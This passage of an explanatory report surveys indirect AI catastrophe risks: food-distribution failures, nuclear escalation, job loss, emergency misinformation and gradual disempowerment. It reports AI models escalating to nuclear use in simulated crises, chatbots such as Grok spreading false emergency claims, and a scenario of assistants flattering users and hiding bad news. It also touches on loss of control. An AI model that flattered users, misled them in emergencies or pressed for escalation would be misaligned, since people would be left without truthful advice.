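|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 2–3 months |
| Half | 12 months | 4–6 months |
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 8–12 months |
| Nine-tenths | 60 months | 20–30 months |

Rationing would make stocks last longer. If people ate 80% of the normal amount and half of the normal supply still arrived, stocks would have to cover only 30% of normal consumption, and six months' worth would last 20 months. But the six-month figure is an average for a whole region, and some countries hold less. Some of the food may be far from the people who need it, or too old to eat by the time they get it.

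On these figures, a country that could still distribute its stocks would face famine only if its food supply stopped completely for about six months or was halved for a year. By comparison, the CrowdStrike failure was mostly repaired within ten days.

Famine could come much sooner if nobody could get food out of the warehouses. People would have to live on what was in shops and kitchens, and on what they could grow or buy directly from farmers. They could go hungry within days, and many could die within a month or two. But this would happen only if officials, warehouse staff and hungry crowds left the food there for weeks because a computer had not approved its release. A loss of fuel or communications is a more believable reason for food not reaching a large city.

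A failure would also have to be very widespread to cause a global catastrophe. If a country that eats 1% of the world's food lost its whole supply, other countries could in principle replace it. To reach the upper end of the threshold that Wescombe and colleagues use, a failure would have to keep a tenth of the world's food from people for years. This could happen if supply stopped completely in countries that eat a tenth of the world's food, or fell by a fifth in countries that eat half of it.

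A shorter failure could do lasting harm if it came just before planting, when farmers need seed, fertiliser and fuel. If distribution failed for several weeks in spring, the next harvest might be smaller. In the model by Moersdorf and colleagues, going from the most nitrogen to none cuts wheat yields by 45%. That is the largest possible effect, and most farmers would get some fertiliser. Still, a failure at planting time in a big exporting country seems the most plausible way for a digital fault to cause a long shortage.

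### Reasons to expect less harm

Farming is much more varied than banking or cloud computing, and it has no single point of failure. Most farmers in the McKinsey survey did not use generative AI for farm work, and those who do can ignore its advice, as many already do when they lack the workers or equipment to follow it. Food stocks have also tended to grow in recent decades. People improvise in an emergency, as the Australian farmers did during the JBS attack, but this will be harder if they have lost the skills to work without automation.

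Trade also helps protect importing countries. Researchers often describe the world's food system as "robust, yet fragile" because it copes well with small shocks but is more vulnerable to large ones. Five countries (China, the United States, India, Russia and Brazil) produce most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, so a failure in a few of them could matter more than failures in many other countries.

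AI also helps to prevent hunger. It can raise yields by helping farmers decide when to plant and water. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026) says that AI is already improving the data collection, event monitoring and forecasts that famine warnings depend on. Because bad weather is the most common cause of the largest crop failures, earlier warnings could save many lives.

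This benefit could become another form of dependence. WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security* reports that warning systems guide billions of dollars of aid, and that deep cuts to humanitarian budgets are increasing the pressure to use AI. The experts warn that if unvetted algorithms replace human analysts, mistakes could lead to deaths. A missed warning could delay the response to a drought.

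It is easier to defend the claim that AI could worsen a food crisis than the claim that it could cause one alone. Jehn and colleagues cite an estimate of an 80% chance this century of simultaneous crop failures that cut world yields by at least 10%. They call such figures highly uncertain, and this one is hard to reconcile with a record of only one shock above 5% in 63 years, unless climate change makes bad harvests much more common. If the estimate is even roughly right, there is a fair chance that a digital failure would happen when food stocks are already low. An outage of a few weeks could then be deadly, even if it would only be a nuisance in a good year.

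### What preparations would help?

Alzuhair recommends training staff to override automated systems and having them practise regularly. Food companies should also let auditors examine the algorithms that allocate food, even if this reveals commercial secrets. Alzuhair does not test how well the training works. Prisma Health's quick recovery from a hurricane suggests that planning helps, but a hospital group is very different from a food warehouse.

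A supermarket group could test a drill cheaply by switching off the approval system at one warehouse for a day, having staff release the food on paper, and counting how many lorries left compared with a normal day. If half the usual number left, the table above would show roughly how long stocks could make up the difference.

An article in The Conversation proposes "digital sandboxes" for farm AI, supervised places where ecologists and friendly hackers can look for problems before farmers use a new system. These could catch a faulty sprayer or an obvious security hole, but would be less useful for showing what happens when thousands of farms and companies use the system together.

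Other researchers want to prepare ways to produce food when normal farming fails. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a 2025 review, covers proven methods, such as moving crops to better places, building greenhouses and growing seaweed. It also covers newer foods, such as sugar made from wood and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas or hydrogen. The review recommends that governments keep trade open and use crops for food before animal feed or biofuel.

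Most of these foods would be more useful after a volcanic eruption than after a long power cut, because a protein factory can work without sunlight but needs electricity and spare parts. Moersdorf and colleagues point out that most of the proposed solutions depend on industry in some way, so after a loss of infrastructure people would mainly have to adapt older ways of farming, using draught animals, manure and crops such as soybeans that take nitrogen from the air.

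Animal feed has been redirected to people before, including in both world wars. There is much less evidence that anyone could scale up the new foods fast enough, and the review lists rapid deployment trials among the research still to be done. Until someone runs those trials, a government seeking protection against a digital failure would get more certain value from local food stocks, paper records and staff who know how to use them.

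## Could AI lead to war or to economic and political breakdown that nobody intends?

A fault in AI could cause a worldwide famine only after many other things had gone wrong. A nuclear war could kill as many people in far fewer steps, and AI could help start one even if every system worked as its designers intended. Mass unemployment and a breakdown of shared information would be serious harms in themselves, but they would probably kill people on a worldwide scale only by contributing to a war, a pandemic or some other emergency.

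### Less time to decide

A land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a government has to detect the launch, decide whether the warning is real and choose a response. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, describes how AI could make this harder even if nobody connects it to nuclear weapons. If one side's AI helps it plan and order conventional attacks much faster, the other side has to react faster and has less time to notice a mistake. An AI recommendation that nobody can explain may also bias a leader towards acting.

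The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) adds that commanders might rely on AI recommendations rather than wait for a detailed analysis. This would be automation bias in a setting where nobody could correct an error afterwards.

AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose it takes 12 minutes to detect and confirm an attack, and AI cuts this to four. Leaders then have eight more minutes to think, unless they respond sooner for fear of losing their missiles.

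### Fear of a disarming strike

Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that a state that doubts it could retaliate after an attack may be tempted to strike early, even if it only wants to defend itself.

A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that a rival is about to attack, D the damage from that attack, and R the damage from the rival's retaliation if your own side strikes first. Striking first then seems to cost less when:

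p > R/D

Suppose leaders expect to lose 100 cities if the rival attacks and 90 if they strike first and the rival retaliates. They would have to be more than 90% sure that an attack was coming. If AI could find most of the rival's missiles, so that retaliation would destroy only 20 cities, the threshold would drop to 20%. The rival can do the same calculation. It may put its forces on alert to protect them, which makes an attack look more likely and raises p. (The numbers are invented, and real leaders have other reasons not to start a nuclear war.)

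The weakest step is finding the weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker would have to locate every submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment. Radar hardly works through seawater, and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. One surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads. The defender can use cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation. Winter-Levy's co-author, Nikita Lalwani, doubted that a president would simply believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's weapons were.

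Some countries are more exposed than others. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the American think tank CSIS, says China's missile submarines are far noisier than American and Russian ones and would probably have to stay in protected waters during a crisis, out of range of most of the United States. China therefore relies heavily on mobile launchers. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* presents a large lead in AI as more dangerous than Winter-Levy does, but its list of what an attacker must achieve is just as demanding.

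These obstacles make a successful disarming strike unlikely, but they do less to prevent a war that starts from fear of one. A government that doubted its forces would survive might plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, as many nuclear powers already do. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, and so would a cyber intrusion into its command network, which the government could mistake for the start of an attack.

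### What AI models do in simulated crises

Leaders may also get bad advice from AI. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on the battlefield, in 95% of the crises and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

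Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though the two sets of games also had different storylines.

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of these cases, the model had chosen a less extreme step, but a random accident in the simulation replaced it with a more aggressive one. The opponent saw the action but not that it was accidental. People imagine an unintended war starting in much this way, but Payne built the accidents into the rules, so the result can't be used to estimate how often they would happen.

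The simulation has other limits. Its rules rewarded winning, some scenarios told the players that their opportunity might not come again, and there were only 21 games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports much less alarming results from a larger test, which collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. When asked how far to escalate a crisis, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and no model chose an attack more than 1.9% of the time. Each question gave a model only one chance to escalate, whereas Payne's games gave it many, against an opponent that was also escalating.

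Inconsistency may be the more worrying result. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again could produce different advice. Neither study tested whether human leaders would follow that advice, and newer models may behave differently.

### Promises to keep people in charge

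Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements. In May 2026 the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, for both informing and carrying out the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. China said in November 2025 that human beings should "take the ultimate responsibility". The nuclear powers have not agreed on what such phrases mean, and the major ones are not discussing how to enforce them.

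In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described covers more than nuclear weapons, but this is one official's account of a conversation.

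Such promises deal with the easiest part of the problem. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, notes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an AI that launches missiles by itself, though they have made no formal commitment against it. The News reports that, according to SIPRI's latest yearbook, AI's role in nuclear systems is probably still limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring. But a promise to keep a human in the loop would still be met if a president had six minutes to decide and a confident AI recommendation on the screen.

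Slowing a crisis down would help more. The European Leadership Network, a security policy group, recommends that governments regularly test the hotlines between them and also use them for AI-related incidents. Other protections are weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to a SIPRI estimate reported by Defence Industry Europe. If a crisis led to a large nuclear exchange, the war itself would cause mass death without any further failure of AI. AI would be one of the factors that had made the war more likely.

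### A sudden loss of work and income

Economic breakdown would take longer to become deadly. Each firm that replaces workers with AI saves money, but if many firms do it at once, they also reduce the income of one another's customers. The government then collects less tax while more people need help.

How bad this gets depends on who receives the savings. In a hypothetical economy worth $8 trillion a year, firms pay $5 trillion in wages. Within two years, AI lets them cut that wage bill by a tenth, or $500 billion. If wages are taxed at 30%, the government loses $150 billion in tax and pays the unemployed $200 billion in benefits. The workers are $150 billion worse off after tax and benefits, and cut their spending by $135 billion.

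If the savings go to business owners in the same country, who pay 15% tax on them and spend 30% of the rest, the owners' extra spending almost makes up for this, but nothing offsets it if the savings go to a foreign AI supplier.

| Who gets the savings | Fall in private spending | Gap in the public budget | Total fall if the government cuts its own spending to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners at home | $8 billion | $275 billion | $283 billion, or 3.5% of the economy |
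| A foreign AI supplier | $135 billion | $350 billion | $485 billion, or 6% of the economy |

These invented figures leave out further rounds of layoffs, which would make the damage worse, and they also leave out lower prices and new jobs, which would reduce it. They suggest that a government able to borrow could prevent much of the damage, and that countries without AI companies of their own could be hit hardest. The same job losses would do less harm if they were spread over 20 years, because they would cut wages by only $25 billion a year and many of the workers would retire or find other work.

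Economists disagree about most of this. Optimists expect cheaper goods to leave people with money to spend on other things, which creates jobs, as happened after earlier waves of automation. Pessimists reply that AI may soon be able to do the new jobs too, and that it could spread faster than people can retrain.

### What the latest job figures show

The United States has not had a sudden collapse in employment. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) puts unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that officials also lowered their earlier job figures for September and October by 78,000. Because early figures can be too high, the first signs of a real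 slump could be easy to miss.

One economist called the jobs report a "shocker". *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes another who called it "awesomely strong", because employers can't add many jobs when almost everyone who wants one has one. The labour force shrank by a million people over the year, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. If all million had been counted as unemployed, the rate would have been about 4.6%, which is still low. Ageing and lower immigration explain at least some of the fall in the labour force.

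The monthly figures can't show how many jobs AI has removed or created. Rainey reports that investment in AI is helping manufacturing add jobs, but the payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found young people's employment falling behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. Pay rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, which is another warning sign. None of this is close to the loss of a tenth of all wages.

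Even a loss that large would not be a global catastrophe by itself. In the Great Depression of the 1930s, unemployment reached about a quarter of the workforce in the United States and was at least as high in Germany. American democracy survived, but in Germany the slump helped bring the Nazis to power, and the war they started killed tens of millions of people. Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on unemployment, but the contrast suggests that the outcome depends heavily on a country's institutions. The weakest part of the argument is therefore the claim that hardship would lead to a political collapse that spreads across borders. It is easier to defend the claim that mass unemployment makes war or failed government more likely.

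### When people can't agree on an emergency

In July 2025, after a powerful earthquake off the coast of Russia, people around the Pacific went online to find out whether to evacuate. Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, repeatedly told users that Hawaii's tsunami warning had been cancelled when it had not, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025).

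Nobody has to be lying for this to happen. Early in an emergency there are few confirmed facts and many rumours. A chatbot may pick up a rumour and state it confidently, and people then share the answer, so the rumour seems to have a second source. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that 11 AI tools gave false information or no answer in 40% of its tests in June 2025, the Arizona Daily Star reports. It warned that chatbots can amplify false claims unintentionally when repetition drowns out reliable information. (Planting lies for a chatbot to repeat would be misuse, even though it exploits the same weakness.)

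Misplaced trust in chatbots makes this worse. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact says that people increasingly use chatbots to verify information, so the last source they consult, and believe, may be the least reliable. After a mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney, the chatbot Grok misidentified a man who had saved lives and falsely claimed that a victim had staged his injuries, according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. People who are misled a few times may start to doubt true warnings.

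When many people rely on the same chatbot, they can also all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 200,000 people in a danger zone ask whether they should leave, and half will follow the answer they get. If one answer in ten wrongly tells people to stay, 10,000 people stay. If they all use the same chatbot and it gives everyone the same wrong answer, 100,000 stay. A correction may come too late, because emergency communication is "almost always a race against time" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, 2025).

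The weakest step in this argument is from false answers to a failed response. These incidents show that chatbots gave false answers, but not how many people acted on them. During a tsunami warning, people also hear sirens, get official alerts on their phones and see their neighbours leaving. A tsunami is also local, while a worldwide catastrophe would need many countries to fail to respond to the same danger.

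Lost trust would probably do most harm by worsening another danger, such as a pandemic, when millions of people have to cooperate for months, or a fast-moving military crisis. Matt Korda, a nuclear weapons researcher at SIPRI quoted by ThePrint, linked false information to the risk of nuclear escalation in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, though he did not tie the false information specifically to AI. AI companies could reduce the risk by having their chatbots repeat official warnings word for word during an emergency, but that would not help people who had already stopped trusting officials.

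## Could dependence on AI become impossible to reverse?

Societies have recovered from most kinds of breakdown. West Germany was a democracy again four years after the Nazis were defeated. Even a long and deadly AI failure would be a setback if people could go back to working without AI, but if they could not, the loss might last as long as humanity does, which would make it an existential catastrophe.

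Dependence on AI could become irreversible without any disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but no longer influence where civilisation is going. They call this loss of influence permanent only if people also have no realistic way to restore it. People delegate decisions all the time and keep the ability to change the rules, so delegation alone does little to show that dependence on AI is irreversible. Anyone who claims that it is has to show that no realistic way to reverse it remains.

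### From "The Machine Stops" to enfeeblement

The idea that dependence on a machine could become impossible to reverse dates back at least to *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), a short story in which people live underground in separate rooms and a single Machine meets all their needs. In the last part, the authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface, and hardly anyone objects. The Machine's designers left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them, and nobody understands the whole Machine. When the music develops faults and the bathwater begins to stink, people complain and then get used to it. Eventually their beds stop appearing, and a committee admits that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself.

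People living on the surface survive to rebuild because they already live without the Machine, so even this collapse is not quite permanent. The story is an argument rather than a forecast. According to NYU's *The Machine Stops*, a commentary for medical readers, Forster called it "a counterblast to one of the heavens of H.G.Wells".

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-authors discuss a similar fear under the name "enfeeblement". *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which draws on their work, describes how it could happen:

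1. People hand small tasks to AI, and each decision makes sense on its own.
2. Because AI systems talk like people, users trust them with medical, financial and other decisions that are beyond the systems' abilities.
3. Unused skills weaken, including the ability to tell when advice is bad, so people rely on AI even more.
4. Some people replace friends with AI companions, which weakens the ties that a community needs in a crisis.
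5. Companies and public bodies automate hiring, lending and legal decisions to keep up with competitors, so there are fewer officials who could take a person's side.
6. Society dismantles so much of what it needs to work without AI that going back becomes "practically impossible", even if everyone can see the danger.

The evidence on the third step is mixed, as the conflicting colonoscopy studies showed. The sixth step matters most to whether dependence becomes permanent, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives no evidence for it and doesn't estimate how much dismantling would be too much. The paper says in a footnote that a collapse from which no civilisation ever recovers is possible but extremely unlikely.

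### How dependence could lock in

Skills could disappear as the people who have them retire, and this could begin before AI can do the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call one cause "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to read scans in ten years may decide not to train as a radiologist. If enough students do the same, hospitals run short of radiologists and have to use AI whether or not it is ready.

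Backup systems usually disappear because they cost money and nobody is using them. Some are easier to replace than others. A hospital can buy paper in an afternoon, but a power company that had removed its manual controls would have to design, order and install new ones, possibly during a blackout.

Competition can keep people dependent on AI even when they want to stop using it. Suppose ten companies make a product for $60 with AI and sell it for $70. Without AI, the product would cost $90 to make. If only one company gave up AI, it would lose $20 on every sale. If all ten gave it up together, they could charge $100 and stay in business. A government could order this within its own borders, but no authority can order every country to do it.

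Institutions may also come to assume that everyone has AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that laws drafted by AI could become too complicated for people to follow without it, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the courts. Bringing back human clerks would then achieve little until someone rewrote the laws. *The AI Risk Spectrum* relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows its effects, but by the time they are clear, society has been built around it.

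Most of these obstacles make a return expensive but not impossible. Governments have forced through very costly changes in emergencies, as when American car factories switched to making weapons in 1942. But those factories still had skilled workers and managers. A country that had lost its skills as well as its equipment would need far longer, and if its food or power supply was failing, it might not have enough time.

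### A model with a point of no return

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, looked for such a point mathematically. Their model follows two abilities, measured on a scale like that of an IQ test. X is the ability to reason about new problems, and Y is the knowledge and skill a person has built up. Each supports the other, and t is time in years:

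dX/dt = 8.37 − 0.244X + 0.125Y

dY/dt = 2.13 − 0.155Y + 0.161X

Without AI, X settles at about 88 and Y at about 105. AI then changes one or more of the coefficients of X and Y by:

ω × R⁴/(R⁴ + 1)

Here R is AI's ability divided by people's, and ω sets the size and direction of the effect. Because of the fourth power, AI has little effect while it is well behind people and almost its full effect once it is well ahead.

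The model does have a point of no return if AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge (the 0.161 in the second equation), perhaps because people stop thinking through what they learn. As AI improves, both abilities decline, which raises AI's ability relative to people's and weakens the link further. If ω is −1.5 times the original coefficient, the stable level vanishes once X has fallen to about 51 and Y to about 33, and no stable state with any knowledge remains. By just before that point, the time people need to recover from a small disturbance has risen from about 28 years to more than 400.

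This result depends on strong assumptions. Jolakoski and colleagues chose the values of ω themselves because they know of no data tracking people's abilities over several years of AI use. With their standard settings, the threshold exists only if ω is at least 1.234 times the original coefficient in size. At full strength, AI would then reverse the link between reasoning and knowledge, so people who reasoned better would end up knowing less. The threshold also depends on how much of people's knowledge would survive without reasoning, which the data do not show. With other settings, AI raises both abilities or makes them rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline an open question.

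They also did not test what would happen if the AI were gone. The original equations would then apply again, and these lead back to 88 and 105 from any starting point, so the trap in this model lasts only while people go on using AI. By this calculation, starting from the threshold, Y would climb from 33 to about 81 in 20 years and 96 in 40. Real recovery could be slower, since the model leaves out teachers, equipment and the retirement of experts.

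### Gradual disempowerment

People might keep using AI because they no longer have the power to stop. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In their account, the economy, culture and governments serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, so they function worse if they neglect people. If AI does all this instead, neglecting people does the systems less harm, and people's deliberate choices also lose much of their influence.

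Their argument starts with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, wages disappear, and so does the spending that companies use to decide what to produce.

People could lose influence in this way while growing richer. As an invented example, suppose people direct $100 trillion of spending a year, growing by 2% annually, while AI systems direct $5 trillion, growing by 20%. After 20 years, people would have almost 50% more to spend, but their share of the total would have fallen from 95% to 44%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can no longer afford necessities.

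Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now create and spread ideas themselves. An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and some models from other companies took on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

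Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped produce public education and wider voting rights, and that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their rulers had needed an educated population. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. AI could have the same effect on a larger scale if most tax came from AI companies. It could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and help a government stop a protest before it began.

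The influence these systems have on one another can spread harm, though it might also keep them in check. For example, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes for decades. Fixing a problem in one system can also weaken another. If a government paid everyone an income from AI profits, it would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the government while it no longer depended on their taxes.

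Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible and might end in extinction. They recommend tracking how much of the economy AI systems direct, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that accept them may fall behind countries that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though they think it is still possible to intervene.

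Oil states are the argument's best historical evidence, but they support only part of it. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive even when a government no longer needs its people's money. But Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work. No country has ever stopped needing its people, so there is no direct test of what would happen if one did.

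### Would owners and voters keep control?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay its author describes as rough notes, replies that people can keep authority without doing the work. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own companies, land and computers. If they do, governments can tax those wages. People with money still decide which films and ideas succeed, and officials keep their legal powers.

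The essay accepts that most people could lose influence, because few own much, but its author doubts that everyone would. In the author's view, the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if competition was about to take away their control, so a small group holding all the power is the likelier danger. The author guesses that all humans losing power, even after the technical problem of aligning AI is solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Others are far more worried. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate in 2024 was a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

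Historical cases suggest that owners could lose power. During the Industrial Revolution, English landowners lost power to industrialists despite their strong starting position. The British monarch still signs every law, but no monarch has refused since 1708. In both cases, though, other people wanted the power and took it. An AI system that faithfully served its owner would not try to take power, so the case that owners would keep their power is strongest if AI is well aligned.

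The essay also describes how owners might lose out if AI is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. In this scenario, about 20 companies compete to sell AI assistants, and the assistants that flatter their users and play down bad news sell best. People develop beliefs that justify giving the assistants more freedom. The few who stay cautious use AI less, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. The author found this version more convincing than expected.

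Dependence on AI could also affect how people vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers AI agents operating through companies with human owners, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that citizens who let AI make all their decisions, including whom to vote for, cannot vote freely. Enfeeblement would then be a political danger, because people would have lost the judgement they need to use their vote. However, voters already take advice from parties and newspapers and can still change their minds. AI advice would be much more dangerous if everyone got it from one source and had no way to check it.

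*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. This may be true, but people could be wrong about how well aligned the AI is, which makes the ability to reverse the decision more valuable. The essay also argues that a gradual problem can wait, since people will understand it better as it develops and can use AI to help solve it. This is a good argument as long as dependence can still be reversed. Like Jedlička's expectation that people will resist, it is weakest where dependence does no visible harm until it is hard to undo.

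### Systemic risk or loss of control?

Researchers classify this scenario differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats it as a systemic risk. Chin's example of "gradual loss of control" is the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Kulveit and colleagues use both labels, with "systemic" in their subtitle and "gradual loss of control of our own civilization" in their summary.

Irreversible dependence on AI does not fit the usual definition of loss of control, because every AI system could do exactly what its owner asked while the economy as a whole met people's needs less and less. If the systems were also misaligned, the two risks would overlap.

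Whether this risk is called loss of control or systemic affects who has to act. Chin points out that developers can do little to prevent gradual loss of control, because it comes from AI that is good at many tasks, which is what customers want. Most of the work would therefore fall to governments and employers. A regulator who saw it as loss of control might rely on developers' tests for disobedient models, all of which a perfectly obedient model would pass. If it is called systemic, developers may leave it to somebody else, as Google DeepMind's safety plan does with structural risks.

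How researchers classify gradual disempowerment also affects comparisons between risks. Counting it as loss of control makes that category look larger and the dangers of dependence look smaller, even if the risks themselves haven't changed. Adding together estimates from researchers who use different labels could count the same scenario twice or miss it altogether.

### Could people relearn the lost skills?

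Institutions have restored skills they had dropped. In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars), when satellite positioning seemed to have made it unnecessary. It began teaching the subject again in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite system.

Relearning celestial navigation was fairly easy for the US Navy. Sextants, textbooks and printed tables still existed, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject. The Navy could also keep using satellites, so it only had to add some lessons. Relearning how to make Fogbank, a nuclear weapons material, was much harder, but the factory's staff could still rely on a working economy. Neither case shows what would happen if a skill had disappeared everywhere, or if people needed it within a month to survive.

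The number of experts who remain could matter a great deal. Suppose a country needs 100,000 people with a certain skill, each expert can train three more every five years, and the new experts then start teaching too. The last column of the table assumes that AI lets each expert train nine instead of three. The table ignores retirements.

| Experts left | Time to reach 100,000 | Time if AI helps them teach |
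|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 20 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 25 years | 15 years |
| 10 | 35 years | 20 years |
| None | Unknown: people would have to rediscover the skill | Depends on whether AI can teach it alone |

If the number of experts falls from 10,000 to ten, recovery takes three and a half times as long, but losing the last ten could make recovery impossible. Keeping even a small group in practice is therefore valuable if the country can cope while they train others, though a 35-year recovery would be too slow to help with a power grid.

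AI could be a good teacher of lost skills, because it can store what the last experts wrote and recorded, and tutor every learner. The guided tutor in Bastani's experiment left pupils' exam results about the same, which is encouraging, but it taught school mathematics, which millions of people can still teach. AI would be less able to teach tacit knowledge that nobody had recorded, such as how a failing pump sounds, and learners would still need real equipment or a good simulator.

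AI also can't teach people a skill during the outage that makes them need it, unless someone has kept a copy that runs on a local computer with its own power supply. AI teaching would be most useful for a planned return to human work, while everything still works. A government could spend years training people to manage without AI, but it would have to pay them to learn a job that a machine already does more cheaply.

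## How do these risks compare with misuse and loss of control?

Paying people to practise work that AI already does would use money that could otherwise help to stop engineered viruses or misaligned AI, so whether it is worth doing depends partly on how the risks compare. On present evidence, misuse and loss of control could kill huge numbers of people in fewer steps than deskilling or an outage could. Unintended war is the main exception. Lost skills and dependence would do the most damage after something else had gone wrong, such as an attack or an AI system escaping control.

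The likelihoods in the table are expert estimates from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely different AI risks were to cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. That bar is much lower than the 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses that Bostrom and Ćirković say would clearly count as a global catastrophe. The table's other rows are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

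| | Misuse | Loss of control | Lost skills, dependence, supply failures and unintended war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible outcome | An engineered pandemic that kills much of humanity | Human extinction, or permanent rule by AI systems | Nuclear war and famine, or a permanent loss of human influence |
| Chance of a catastrophe by 2030, according to the experts | 21% for weapons and cyberattacks | About 17% for misaligned AI | More than 5% for overreliance on AI |
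| Speed | Hours for a cyberattack, months for a pandemic | Anything from days to decades | Minutes for a war, days for an outage, decades for lost skills |
| Warning signs | Smaller attacks, and tests of what models help people do | Misbehaviour in tests and in use | Smaller outages, and tests of how well people work without AI |
| Reversibility | Survivors could probably rebuild | Perhaps none | Good while some experts and equipment remain |
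| Quality of evidence | Real attacks, but no AI-assisted mass killing | Real incidents that did limited harm | Experiments and real outages, but no catastrophe |
| What can be done | Restrict access, monitor use, strengthen defences | Improve training, testing, containment and monitoring | Practise without AI, keep backups and food stocks, slow crises down |

### The disputed entries

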